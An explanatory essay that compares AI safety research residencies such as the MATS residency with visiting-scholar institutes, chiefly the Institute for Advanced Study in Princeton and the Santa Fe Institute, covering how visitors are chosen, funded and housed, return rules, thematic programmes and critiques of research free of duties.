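# What AI safety residencies can learn from visiting-scholar institutes in mathematics and science

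## What a visiting-scholar institute is and what it has to decide

A visiting-scholar institute is a research institute where most of the researchers are temporary visitors. They stay for some weeks, a term or a year, then return to a post elsewhere, usually at a university, or move to a new one. Abraham Flexner, an American education reformer, founded the best known, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in 1930. *The Institutes for Advanced Study and Open Science* (van Geelen and Garsten, 2026) cites an estimate that some 150 institutes worldwide have followed its example. *The Global Diversity of Institutes for Advanced Study* (Padberg, 2020) puts the number at 100 to 150, most of them inside universities. Padberg manages one in Bielefeld, Germany, and visited more than thirty others. Later examples in the sciences include the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico (1984), the Isaac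 Newton Institute for mathematics in Cambridge, England (1992), and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California (2012).

Organisations that work on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, now host visiting researchers too. They usually call the stays residencies or fellowships. They have to arrange much of what the older institutes have been arranging for decades.

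### Why leave a university for a term

University researchers divide their time between research, teaching, examining and committees. Flexner thought this multiplicity of purposes made American universities unhappy places for scholars, and he wanted an institute devoted almost entirely to research. According to van Geelen and Garsten, this focus still defines visiting-scholar institutes, where visitors spend an extended period on research of their own choosing, free of teaching and most other duties. Padberg quotes the head of the Berlin institute, who calls the relationship between institution and visitor "asymmetrical", meaning that the institute serves its visitors without requiring any particular output from them.

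Visitors get company as well as quiet. Quiet alone would hardly justify the move, since a sabbatical at home provides a fair amount of it. *U.S. Research Institutes in the Mathematical Sciences* (1999), by a committee of the National Research Council, includes comments from mathematicians about their stays. One, who had spent a semester at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley, disagreed that a good conference offers much the same stimulation, because the issues became clear only through "continuing contact over a period of time". Another, who had run a year's programme at the Institute for Mathematics and Its Applications in Minneapolis, reported many joint papers that nobody would have written otherwise. Seeding a collaboration means causing joint work between people who would not have worked together without the visit.

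In the committee's best story, the Berkeley institute deliberately ran two programmes side by side in the mid-1980s. Vaughan Jones worked on operator algebras, a branch of analysis. While talking with topologists from the other programme, he noticed that a set of relations under discussion looked like the ones that define the braid group, which describes algebraically how strands cross over one another. The correspondence gave him a new way to tell knots apart and helped earn him a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. He probably would not have had that conversation at a conference on either subject.

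The committee had asked for these testimonials, and people whose term produced nothing had less reason to write in. The testimonials show what a visit can do at its best, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

A grant also pays for research time, but the researcher normally spends it among the same colleagues as before. A permanent job elsewhere brings new colleagues, but also new duties. Hiring permanently is a large risk for the employer, who may be choosing a colleague for thirty years. An institute that invites someone for a term risks much less, so it can more easily take on an odd subject or an unproven person. Padberg similarly distinguishes these institutes from ordinary research centres, which keep a permanent research staff and stay with their themes for a long time.

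The difficulty of moving counts against long visits. The National Research Council committee observed that more and more researchers had a working spouse, which made long visits hard for young people without a permanent post and for senior people on sabbatical. Most institutes had added shorter stays in response. The share of American mathematicians' papers with a co-author abroad had risen from 13% in 1981 to nearly 25% in 1993, and the committee thought email and fax had helped make such work easier. But it held that videoconferencing could not replace extended contact in person. This was the untested judgement of experienced mathematicians, made long before video calls became routine.

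### Six decisions

Anyone who sets up such an institute has to decide who picks the subject, who picks the visitors, how long they stay, who pays them, how many permanent researchers to have, and what happens after the visit.

Some institutes let each visitor choose a subject. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in Palo Alto, which opened in 1954 with money from the Ford Foundation, invited forty to fifty scholars a year on these terms and for decades supported only individual projects. Other institutes run thematic programmes, in which invited researchers spend several weeks or months working on one announced subject. Outside researchers, called the organisers, usually propose and run the programme. Some institutes combine the two approaches. Padberg describes a school at Princeton that announces a theme each year, which about half of its visitors take up. Free choice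 suits people with strong ideas of their own, but their neighbours may not be able to follow their work. Visitors to a thematic programme share a vocabulary, but the programme excludes people whose best ideas lie outside its theme.

Permanent faculty can choose the visitors, as they do at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where they select about 200 a year from more than 1,500 applicants, according to *Applying to IAS*. Organisers can also choose them. At the Center for Interdisciplinary Research in Bielefeld, two or three scholars apply together to lead a research group and are then responsible for choosing its members. Organisers know the subject and who is good at it, but they may invite people they already work with, which leads to few new collaborations.

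Longer stays allow deeper work but leave room for fewer visitors, and most institutes offer a mix. In the Minneapolis programme, some visitors stayed for the whole academic year, some for one or two quarters, and some for two to four weeks, while others came for a single workshop. In recent years the Palo Alto institute has also hosted groups that meet there at regular intervals over three to five years. Somebody with small children or a laboratory to run may only be able to make several short visits.

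Visitors often draw their income from more than one source. The home university may continue part of a salary as sabbatical pay, and the institute tops it up. For 2026–27, the American Historical Association lists a maximum stipend of $80,000 for a full academic year at the Institute for Advanced Study's School of Historical Studies in Princeton. The institute's earlier *Announcement of Memberships* let visitors add sabbatical salary or other grants, but cut the stipend if the total exceeded their normal pay. This rule lets the budget support more people, but it works only for visitors who have an employer. Institutes also have to secure their own funding. *View from AIM* (2026) reports that the American Institute of Mathematics received only "Excellent" ratings for its latest proposal to the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of mathematics institutes. The foundation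 awarded the five-year grant but cut the budget dramatically. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, near Palo Alto, gave up its independence for financial reasons in 2008 and joined Stanford University.

An institute can have no permanent researchers, as was the case at Palo Alto when it opened. Princeton had twenty-five in 2020–21, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Spotlight 2020–21*. The Santa Fe Institute has about 30 professors and postdoctoral fellows on site at any one time and ties to 110 more researchers whose main jobs are elsewhere, according to *SFI In Depth*. Permanent researchers attract visitors, judge applications and remember what the institute tried five years ago. They also shift the institute towards their own interests, and many of Princeton's visitors work on subjects related to the faculty's. An institute without permanent researchers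 can change field every year, but it must rely on outsiders' judgement.

After a visit, an institute may let its tie with the scholar lapse, limit it or maintain it. A return rule limits how soon or how often a past visitor may come back. The history school at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has a strict one, allowing two memberships in a lifetime and requiring a five-year wait after a full-year stay, according to the institute's *Additional Information*. Santa Fe's outside network instead keeps people attached for years. A return rule lets more people in, but it can also separate co-authors halfway through a paper, because joint work that starts in the middle of a term is rarely finished by the end.

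An invented case shows all six. Three outside organisers propose a four-month programme on random networks, and an institute's scientific board approves it. A probabilist at a provincial university applies, and the organisers accept her. Her university keeps paying half her salary, and the institute uses a foundation grant to pay the other half and her rent. The director is the only permanent researcher in the building, so nearly everyone she meets is also a visitor. In the sixth week she starts a paper with an epidemiologist from another country, and it is half done when the programme ends. The institute can pay for them both to return for one week the next summer, but its rules bar her from another long stay for three years.

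### Why AI safety organisations run residencies

AI safety is research on how to prevent AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Some of this research is experimental, such as testing what a model can do or working out what happens inside it. Other work is mathematical or concerns policy and governance.

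An AI safety residency is a funded or hosted stay at an AI safety organisation, lasting from some weeks to two years, for people who do their own research or research under light guidance. One reason to offer residencies is that the field is young and has few obvious homes in universities. MATS, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, opened a residency to applicants in August 2026. *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes it as a place for work that does not fit neatly into academic or industry settings. *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, the page on the residency's tracks, asks for people who "can't find an obvious home" for their research programme. MATS wrote these descriptions to recruit residents, so they are weaker evidence than a count of university posts would be. Still, it would be unlikely to plan for up to 30 residents a year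 if it thought departments were hiring them.

Many of the people AI safety wants are trained in other fields. The Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, advertised AI safety fellowships in *Centre for Mathematical AI* for holders of doctorates in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience, conditional on funding. Iliad, a group that promotes applied mathematics for AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), describes its three-week introduction to the field in *Announcing* (2026) and selects applicants by estimated mathematical strength. Moving into AI safety can mean giving up a career elsewhere. Mike Winer left a promising one in physics in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit with eight employees, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relates from The New York Times in *Un geniu al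 fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*. A residency lets someone try the field first. MATS lists academics considering a sabbatical among the people its program is meant for.

The work is also concentrated in a few cities. MATS has offices in London, Berkeley and Washington, and its list of neighbours covers much of the field: the UK government's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind in London; the evaluation group METR and the companies Anthropic and OpenAI around Berkeley; and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Washington. A researcher with a post in Sydney or São Paulo meets few people from such organisations in an ordinary year. Antena 3 reports that some outsiders regard the Berkeley community as an echo chamber whose members share houses and a building and hold the same grim predictions. Visitors who keep a job elsewhere might make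 the community slightly less insular, or they might adopt its views and take them home.

A residency differs from a mentored fellowship, the more familiar kind of programme in AI safety, in who chooses the research question. In a mentored fellowship, an experienced researcher sets the project and a newcomer learns by carrying it out. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs one called MARS, which matches students and early-career researchers with more than 20 projects; one for mathematicians uses category theory, an abstract language for comparing mathematical structures. MATS is best known for a mentored programme and set its initial phase at 12 weeks for summer 2026. Its residency lasts 6 to 24 months, and the resident proposes the research. MATS calls the advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight". The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since residents still have a progress review about every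 twelve weeks, which the Berlin idea of a visitor who owes no output would rule out.

### Copying and resemblance

A residency's resemblance to an older institute is not enough to show that its founders borrowed the design. For some institutes, though, there is a record of borrowing. Padberg says the institutes in Dublin (1940) and near Paris (1958) were founded on the Princeton model. The evidence is stronger for Bielefeld. In 1969 a delegation from the new centre toured three American institutes, including those in Princeton and Palo Alto, and wrote a report that judged Palo Alto the best organised. Bielefeld then borrowed selectively. It took temporary fellowships from Palo Alto and the ideal of free research from Princeton, but replaced individual fellowships with groups.

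Padberg writes that the national institutes that opened from 1970 in the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden resemble Palo Alto in size and structure, and cites no document in which their founders say they took the design from there. They may well have done so, but each of the six decisions has only a handful of workable answers, and people with similar problems will often arrive at the same one independently. The National Research Council committee wrote that many institutes abroad were "modeled on" American ones, but it did not name them, so its remark cannot establish whether any particular institute was.

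The same test applies to AI safety. MATS looks for people who would thrive in a "research-institute-like context", which shows that its staff were thinking of research institutes in general. But MATS doesn't name an institute or a feature it took from one, so this evidence shows only that the two designs are similar.

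## The Institute for Advanced Study: permanent faculty choose free visitors (from 1930)

Abraham Flexner founded the Institute for Advanced Study in 1930 with money from the philanthropists Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, and became its first director. The Institute's *Faculty and Members 2024–2025* (2024) reprints statements by the donors and by Flexner. In June 1930 the donors wrote to the first trustees that race, religion and sex must not count, directly or indirectly, in choosing staff or admitting students. In October Flexner described a group of scholars who, together with "their pupils and assistants", would push past the limits of existing knowledge and train others to carry on.

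So the donors wanted the Institute to avoid the discrimination common at American universities of the time, and Flexner wanted it to avoid their many competing purposes. Teaching the pupils mentioned in his statement never became its main work. The Institute charges no tuition and relies on gifts and grants. Most of the people who work there are selected visiting scholars, called Members, and nearly all of them already have doctorates.

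### A membership, step by step

The Institute has four Schools, for historical studies, mathematics, natural sciences and social science, and each picks its own Members. Historians who wanted to spend 2026–27 there had to apply by 15 October 2025, eleven months before the first term began. According to the Middle East Studies Association's *Call for Applications* (2025), they needed a doctorate, a CV, a research proposal of at most 1,500 words and a one-page bibliography. Only those who had earned their doctorates in 2019 or later had to send reference letters. For 2023–24 the Institute also required historians to have published at least three substantial articles, but they did not need a current university job.

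The School's permanent professors then choose. Their main criterion is the expectation that the stay will result in "work of significance and originality". This is a forecast about a single stay, so a young scholar with a good plan can in principle beat a famous one without one. The criterion also leaves a great deal to the professors' judgment. The four Schools have twenty-five professors, about six each, who have their own interests, although the Institute also takes people in areas that none of its professors covers.

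A historian accepted for one term can receive up to $40,000, half the full-year maximum. The Institute for Advanced Study adds travel money, from $50 for visitors from New York to $1,750 for those from Asia, Africa or Oceania, and doubles it for visitors who bring their families. People with full sabbatical pay can come without a stipend. The School of Mathematics offers salaries and housing on campus, according to *Applying for Membership in the School of Mathematics*.

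The two terms of 2026–27 last just under thirteen weeks each, so a historian's full year includes about six months of term. Mathematicians can stay for two to eleven months, and postdoctoral Members for one or two years.

Members have almost no duties beyond living in or near Princeton. The Institute expects them to discuss any long absence beforehand, though trips to attend conferences or see co-authors are fine. The history school also has a lesser status, Visitor, for people whose stay overlaps with term by two months at most. Visitors get no stipend and no guaranteed office. Princeton University's full professors cannot become Members of the history school, which keeps the places for people from farther away.

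### How many people come

Published figures for the Institute's size range from 190 to 272, largely because they include different groups of people. The familiar figure of about 200 a year is the number of Members selected, at most about 13% of those who apply. The Institute's printed directory for 2010–11 lists about 190 Members and 28 permanent professors.

Local newspaper reports give higher numbers. Town Topics (2018) reported 268 visiting scholars from 116 institutions at the start of the autumn term. Gilpin (2023), in *IAS Fall Term is Underway with 272 New, Returning Scholars*, counted 272 people from 105 institutions, alongside 25 permanent professors and 20 retired ones. As the headline indicates, Gilpin's figure includes people in the second or later year of a stay, who were not selected that year. The larger totals probably also include people who are not Members, since the 2024–25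 directory, which gives a figure of some 250 researchers a year, lists Visitors, research associates and visiting professors as well as Members.

On any of these counts, temporary researchers greatly outnumber permanent ones, by about seven to one in 2010–11 and eleven to one in 2023.

### Coming back

The history school makes former Members wait five years before returning, or three if they came for a single term. It allows a scholar at most two memberships in a lifetime, counting those in the other three Schools, and at most three stays as a Visitor. The professors prefer first-time applicants when all else is equal. In the Institute's example, a Member who stayed for the whole of 2021–22 can return in autumn 2027 at the earliest, and one who stayed only for autumn 2021 can return in spring 2025.

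Suppose the School had forty full-year places. Under the rule, nobody who held one in 2021–22 could hold one again before 2027–28, so the six classes from 2021–22 to 2026–27 would contain 240 different people. Without the rule, if a quarter of each class after the first had already held a place during those years, the number would be 190. The rule thus lets in fifty more people, but it keeps out those who had reason to come back soon.

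The School of Mathematics does not mention a waiting period or lifetime limit in its instructions to applicants, though it may apply an unadvertised limit. Some mathematicians came repeatedly, at least in earlier decades. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Space for Discovery* (2026) calls the geometer Frederick Almgren a frequent Member and the topologist William Browder a frequent Visitor. The difference between the Schools makes sense if historians mostly write alone and so have few co-authors to lose touch with.

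The Institute keeps in touch with past Members mainly through social events. Its alumni association recently held a museum tour in Sydney and a trivia night in Leeds.

### Special years and summer groups

Most Members pursue their own projects, and the Institute mostly relies on tea, meals and seminars to bring them together. In the School of Mathematics, the professors also pick a topic each year, one they consider important and ready for progress, and recruit senior mathematicians and others to work on it together, as Town Topics' *Three 2026 Fields Medalists Highlight IAS’ Unique Research Environment* (2026) explains. The School calls this a special year. It is a thematic programme whose subject is chosen by permanent faculty, whereas at other institutes a committee chooses among proposals from outside.

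A distinguished visiting professor often leads the special year. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, led the 2025–26 year on arithmetic geometry and related subjects. Michael Hutchings of Berkeley leads the next, described in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Special Year on Conformally Symplectic Dynamics and Geometry*. In 2023–24, two of the Institute's own professors, Bhargav Bhatt and Jacob Lurie, organised the events.

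The special year takes up about 20 of the School's roughly 85 memberships. A National Science Foundation grant abstract, reproduced by Grantome, puts the share at a third of about 70 long-term visitors, so both figures imply 20 to 23 people. Most of the mathematicians in the building are therefore working on something else, and they can drop in on the programme. After the 2016–17 special year, on a subject between geometry and physics, the organisers listed 26 participants and warned that the list was approximate. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The 2016-17 IAS program on Homological Mirror Symmetry* calls the boundary between the programme and the rest of the School "somewhat blurry".

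The School also runs a small scheme for people who already work together. For summer 2027 it will host up to five groups of two to four people for two or three weeks, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *2027 Summer Collaborators* (2026). A National Science Foundation grant pays for travel, housing, daily expenses and offices, and the School encourages applicants with little other research money. The scheme's maximum capacity has halved from 120 person-weeks to 60 since summer 2024, when the School offered up to six groups of two to five people as much as four weeks, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *2024 Summer Collaborators* (2023).

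These summer visits help collaborators who live on different continents finish papers they have already started. Applicants must arrive with a shared project, so the visits don't start new collaborations.

### The year that produced a book

The 2012–13 special year is unusually well documented because several participants described it publicly. Its subject was univalent foundations, a new way to formulate the basis of mathematics so that computers can check proofs.

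Mathematicians usually assume that their proofs could, with enough patience, be rewritten as statements about sets, but hardly anyone does this. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a fully written-out proof, and some proof assistants are based on type theory instead of set theory. In type theory, each object belongs to a type, much as a value in a computer program is a number or a piece of text. Around the time of the special year, researchers were exploring an unexpected link between type theory and homotopy theory, the study of continuous deformation. They could treat a type as a space, its objects as points, and a proof that two objects are equal as a path between those points.

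Vladimir Voevodsky, a permanent professor at the Institute, added the univalence axiom, (A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B), where "≃" means equivalence. Roughly, it lets mathematicians treat two structures as identical if they match in every relevant respect. For example, whole numbers written in binary and whole numbers written as rows of strokes are different types, but they correspond exactly, so a theorem about one can be carried over to the other. Mathematicians had always done this informally, and the axiom made it a legitimate step in a formal proof.

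The subject needed logicians, computer scientists and topologists, who rarely work in the same place. Voevodsky organised the year with two Members: Steve Awodey, a logician in the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon, and Thierry Coquand, a computer scientist from Gothenburg. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013) gives about 25 participating Members. Awodey and Coquand's account for the Institute, *Univalent Foundations and the Large-Scale Formalization of Mathematics*, gives 32 researchers, and the catalogue entry for the resulting book, *Homotopy Type Theory*, by Aczel, Ahrens and colleagues, lists 56 people. These figures are consistent. The 56 names run through the alphabet three times, in groups of 26, six and 24. The group of six includes visiting students, so Members and students together make 32, and the last 24 were probably short-term visitors.

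In the autumn Peter Aczel, a logician from Manchester, started a study group on how to write type theory in ordinary mathematical prose. As Shulman (2013) recounts in *The HoTT Book*, the group met a few times, had some good arguments, and found that it needed something definite to argue about. Its members began writing up their recent results in the new style, and called the pieces chapters to give them some coherence. Nobody had come to write a book, but eventually they noticed that they had the beginnings of a real one.

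They then set a deadline of 7 December for a first draft and scheduled a progress meeting every Tuesday at 1:30, according to their working page, which nLab preserves. Mike Shulman was "technical dictator" and Aczel "logical dictator", although years later Shulman could not remember what Aczel's title had meant. The page listed one or two coordinating authors for each chapter, or marked it "open" for a volunteer. Guillaume Brunerie, a visiting student, had the chapter on homotopy theory.

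When people disagreed about a symbol, they typed a command named after the concept, and the group could later change the symbol throughout the book by editing one line. This prevented many quarrels. The group kept the text on GitHub, a website where programmers share and merge their work. Andrej Bauer, a Member from Ljubljana, thought the group's openness mattered more than the software. He wrote in *The HoTT book* (Mathematics and Computation, 2013) that people shared half-formed ideas and forgot who had done what, so they later had to reconstruct the history.

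The book came out on 20 June 2013. Bauer describes it as 600 pages that two dozen mathematicians wrote in less than half a year. In Homotopy Type Theory's *The HoTT Book* (2013), Awodey gives the figures as 500 pages, 40 authors and nine months. Nine months fits better, since the project began in the autumn, and Bauer may be counting only the period of heavy writing. The book has no official number of authors because it credits the programme as a whole. In a later discussion on the Category Theory Zulip, a chat server, Shulman said this had spared everyone from judging who had contributed enough. He added that the people who wrote large amounts of text would roughly have fitted around one big table.

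It is less clear whether the year in Princeton was necessary. In the same discussion, Awodey compared it to living together on a spaceship, with daily seminars, meals and walks, and thought that doing everything online would have been very different. Shulman agreed that being together had helped a lot, but thought a dispersed group could manage if one or a few people had a coherent vision and the power to edit everything. In a 2023 remark recorded on the nForum, Bauer credited Aczel's initiative and wrote that without him there would have been no book.

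These views are compatible. Aczel's group led to a book because a couple of dozen people with the right knowledge had no other obligations that year. The field already existed, and Shulman notes that some of the book's contents had been published or were common knowledge among specialists before the programme. The special year therefore deserves much of the credit for the book but less for the subject. It is also one of the School's successes, described by people who took part, so it is weak evidence about an average special year.

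Some of the ties lasted. Brunerie had found the field through a search engine as a master's student. In his doctoral thesis, *On the homotopy groups of spheres in homotopy type theory* (2016), he thanks the organisers for letting him take part and names ten people he has worked with, nine of whom are on the list of 56. The field is so small that he might have met most of them anyway, but perhaps not while he was still a student. Rijke, another student participant, later wrote a textbook, *Introduction to Homotopy Type Theory* (2022), in which he thanks Awodey for advice throughout the writing and Bauer for a postdoctoral job in Ljubljana. An online seminar on the subject, HoTTEST, was still running in late 2025.

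Some collaborations in Princeton need less organisation than this. In 2024 a visiting graduate student, Gianmarco Caldini, was puzzling over a proof that Almgren and Browder had promised in a paper decades earlier but never published. His landlady introduced him to Browder, who was her neighbour. Caldini, Browder and Caldini's mentor, the Institute professor Camillo De Lellis, dug out the old notes and produced a new proof, Browder's last work before he died in February 2025. Caldini met the landlady because, as a student, he did not live in the Institute's housing, though the Institute presents the collaboration as a product of its special environment.

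### Does freedom from duties make researchers sterile?

The best-known critic of the arrangement is the physicist Richard Feynman, who was a graduate student at nearby Princeton University around 1940. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he pities the great minds at the Institute who had no classes to teach and no obligations. He argues that everyone has periods without ideas, and that teachers can still feel useful during them because they have lectures to give. Going over elementary material may also suggest something new, and students ask questions that their professor has stopped asking. A person whose only task is to think starts to feel guilty or depressed when no ideas come. Feynman also thought the Institute's theorists lacked contact with experimenters. He said he would never accept a job without teaching.

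Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, made a harsher criticism in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He claimed that the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, because their work was superb before they arrived and merely good afterwards, he said. He thought fame made scientists feel that only great problems were worthy of them, so they stopped working on the small problems that grow into great ones.

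Both complaints fit permanent professors much better than Members. The gloomy thinker Feynman describes is there indefinitely, whereas a Member leaves after a term or a year and usually goes back to students and committees. Members also arrive with a plan they wrote eleven months earlier, so they rarely start from nothing. A Member can still go a whole thirteen-week term without ideas, and knowing that the term will end may make this worse.

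Hamming's comparison also lacks a control group. An institute that hires people at the height of their powers should expect many of them to do less impressive work later, wherever they go. To show that the Institute caused the decline, he would have needed to compare them with equally eminent scientists who stayed at their universities. The Institute's usual defence, that 44 of the first 62 Fields Medallists have been professors or Members, is no stronger, because it counts everyone who ever spent time there, whether before or after the work that won the medal.

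Voevodsky is at least a counterexample to Hamming's explanation. He already had a Fields Medal and a permanent post at the Institute when he turned to proof assistants, and a 2009 course on programming languages at Princeton University was important to his thinking. His special year also had little of the idleness that worried Feynman, since participants had to defend their ideas to one another every week. Feynman's account leaves out this thinking with others, but a view of the Institute quoted in Town Topics' report on the 2026 medallists includes it: "nothing to do but think with yourself and think with others".

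The objection is strongest for young researchers who stay two years or more, when they might otherwise be learning to teach. The School of Mathematics has a post that would partly answer it. Veblen Research Instructors, who have recently finished their doctorates, spend two years teaching and doing research at Princeton University and one year doing only research at the Institute.

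## The Santa Fe Institute: a small core and a large outside network (from 1984)

Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics who worked at Caltech, as Feynman did, helped found the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. He wanted it to differ fundamentally from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which in his view had no experimental work, gave no degrees and saw little collaboration between different kinds of scholars. Li Vigni (2025) quotes him in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, a history drawn from archives and interviews. The founders achieved the collaboration he wanted, but the institute never had laboratories or gave degrees.

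### An institute without departments

Most of the founders were senior scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs. George Cowan, the Institute's first president, was a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later sat on President Reagan's White House Science Council. *Review of the Santa Fe Institute* (Dillon, 2001) takes most of the early history from a popular book by the journalist Mitchell Waldrop. In this account, Cowan had watched physics split into subfields with their own methods and conferences, and on the council he saw distinguished colleagues struggle with any problem broader than a specialty. He thought science was being fragmented by reductionism, which explains a thing by studying its parts in isolation, though he had nothing against the approach itself and observed that it had generally been the way to win a Nobel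 Prize.

The founders thought a remedy might come from computers and from nonlinear dynamics, the study of systems in which a small change can have a disproportionate effect. Physicists had begun to find regularities in such systems by simulating them, and the founders hoped the same methods would work in other sciences. They argued for months about what the new institute should study. Some favoured computer science, which Gell-Mann thought too narrow and too well established. They then held two small conferences, where speaker after speaker described simple elements whose combined behaviour was hard to predict from the elements themselves. The founders called this complexity and deliberately left the word vague so that almost any science would fit.

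A subject like this has no natural department, and the Santa Fe Institute never created departments. It explains the idea with a remark about "really good people who were crossing disciplines". One announcement credits the remark to Cowan, and another, *SFI welcomes four new external researchers*, credits it to his co-founder David Pines.

### What money and neighbours decided

The Institute has no tenure either, but there is little sign that the founders objected to tenure. Li Vigni found a 1984 document that sets a fundraising target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty chairs, $60 million for a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and seminar rooms. Professors usually hold chairs permanently, so the founders were probably planning for a large permanent faculty. The annual budget was about $100,000 in the first year, passed $1 million by 1988 and levelled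 off at around $12 million in the early 2000s. That could pay for visitors and fixed-term appointments, but not for the campus the founders had imagined.

By 2001 some residents defended the lack of tenure as a principle. Some researchers told Dillon they wanted permanent posts because collaborations would last longer. Others told him the constant stream of visitors made the institute productive, and they feared it would stagnate without them. Mark Newman, a physicist who had been there for five years, was sorry his time was nearly up.

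The Institute's home also depended on what it could afford. It rented rooms in Santa Fe in 1985, moved into a former convent in 1987, and bought a mansion in the hills in 1994 with money that Cowan gave. Some neighbours wrote to the newspapers about traffic, future building and what would happen if the Institute went bankrupt and sold the house. The town allowed the purchase but banned student dormitories and laboratories. The Institute's vice president assured the authorities that its researchers used only whiteboards and computers for their experiments.

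Li Vigni argues that the Institute's budget, its site and the habits of the physicists who ran it turned complexity science into a field of computer modelling. The budget and the physicists probably mattered much more than the site. The Institute had already gone about nine years without a laboratory when the town banned one, and several of its founders were enthusiastic about computing from the start. In 1996 the Institute tried to make up for the lack of experiments by promising special consideration to postdoctoral applicants who planned to collect data elsewhere.

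An institute that needs only offices, computers and a few long-term staff is cheap to imitate. By 2012 there were more than sixty complexity institutes worldwide, though not all of them followed Santa Fe. Li Vigni has evidence that a few borrowed from it. He cites an interview with the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam for the claim that the New England Complex Systems Institute, founded in 1996, copied Santa Fe's mixture of private and government money. Michel Morvan, who directed a similar institute in Lyon, was on Santa Fe's external faculty from 2004 to 2013.

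### The people in the building

The Santa Fe Institute has about 30 researchers on site and 110 outside, at 86 institutions, according to an undated FAQ. Over 1,500 people a year come for visits, meetings, events and courses. *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship (multiple positions) at Santa Fe Institute*, a job advertisement reposted by appliedeconjobs, gives averages of 12 resident faculty, 17 postdoctoral fellows and 1,000 visitors a year. Its visitor count may be lower because it leaves out students or people who attend only public events.

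The resident faculty come closest to being permanent. They hold renewable five-year terms, do their own research, host visitors and help choose the postdoctoral fellows. More than 125 people applied when the Institute advertised for full-time residents in early 2025, according to *A Message from SFI Vice President for Science* (2025).

Postdoctoral fellows outnumber the professors. They can stay for up to three years and receive money for collaborations. Some work on a particular grant-funded project, while others choose their own subjects. In January 2026 the institute's resident researchers set aside most of two weeks to interview eight candidates for the second kind of fellowship.

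Ordinary visits are short. *A Message from SFI Vice President for Science* (Dunne, 2017) lists 18 visits for November and December 2017, each with a named host. Half lasted less than a week, and the longest lasted three weeks. People request visits by writing to the science office, which in 2025 still had space for July and August.

The summer schools bring in people at the start of their careers. The main one, which dates from 1988, takes about 50 participants for four weeks of lectures and group projects, according to the Santa Fe Institute. A smaller workshop takes ten doctoral students in the social sciences for two weeks and helps them model the systems they already study. More than a thousand people had attended the summer schools by 2010, and Li Vigni later met several of them at complexity institutes in other countries.

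One person can pass through nearly all of these groups. Laura Fortunato, an anthropologist, attended the Institute's summer school in Beijing in 2006 as a doctoral student in London, and first visited Santa Fe in 2009. She became a postdoctoral fellow in 2010, stayed for over three and a half years, and left for a post at Oxford. She joined the external faculty in 2015, visited every year, and returned for a six-month sabbatical in October 2017. She planned to organise a working group for researchers from Oxford and Santa Fe during the sabbatical.

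### External faculty: a tie that lasts

External faculty are researchers who have a long-term, renewable affiliation with the Institute but whose main job is elsewhere. They come for repeated stays, teach in the summer schools and organise meetings. The Institute also hopes they will spread its methods at their home institutions. Its grants office helps them write funding proposals, as it does for residents.

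The Institute appoints new external faculty every year. In at least one round, announced in *SFI board and faculty appointments*, the terms were three years. The climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber had a slightly longer first term, from January 2010 to June 2013. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which he directed, reported in *Schellnhuber joins Santa Fe Institute* (2010) that he was elected for his contributions to science and to Santa Fe's research. The yearly announcements list new members' names and affiliations, but not who proposed them, who voted or how the Institute decides on renewals.

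Renewal seems to be common. *SFI welcomes new External Faculty 2024* (2024) and earlier announcements list nine appointments in 2022, eight in 2023 and seven in 2024, and the Institute's autumn 2025 message lists 11 for that year. The average is almost nine a year. If the total remains near 110, the average member stays for about twelve years, or four terms. Some stay much longer. Ricard Solé, a physicist and biologist from Barcelona, joined in 1997. Twenty years later he visited for three weeks, at the same time as two colleagues from his university, and helped run a two-day working group.

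The history school at Princeton allows two memberships in a lifetime, but the French ecologist Michael Hochberg has spent a month at Santa Fe in many summers. Residents can therefore ask him about ageing or ecology, though regular visitors leave fewer summer places for newcomers. Hochberg told the Santa Fe Institute in 2021 that he met Jennifer Dunne, a resident researcher who later became vice president for science, at a conference in 2003, and that she invited him for the following year. Recruiting this way tends to bring in people whom members already know.

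External faculty can also become resident faculty. The biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu moved from the external faculty to a part-time resident professorship after three years. The physicist James Crutchfield divided his time between Berkeley and Santa Fe for several years before taking a full-time post. By then the institute and the researcher already knew each other, which lowers the risk of a hire.

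### A working group, from proposal to paper

A working group is a small invited meeting on one open question, usually lasting a few days. Researchers propose one by submitting a form and a budget to the science office. Dunne considers the proposals, and at the start of the pandemic she also invited ideas for "Flash Workshops" that people could organize quickly, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Matrix* (2020). The Institute scheduled eight working groups of two to five days at its main campus for spring 2025, on subjects including electricity regulation, unconscious attitudes and the evolution of music.

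The money comes from several places. A trustee, Jerry Murdock, paid for two groups in August 2025, one of them on power in the ancient city of Teotihuacan and among the Maya. That month Karen Willcox, an external professor, used her own National Science Foundation grant for a group on digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real object. Grantome also lists a broader grant from the foundation, $310,000 for 2013 to 2017, that helped pay for workshops, working groups and teaching.

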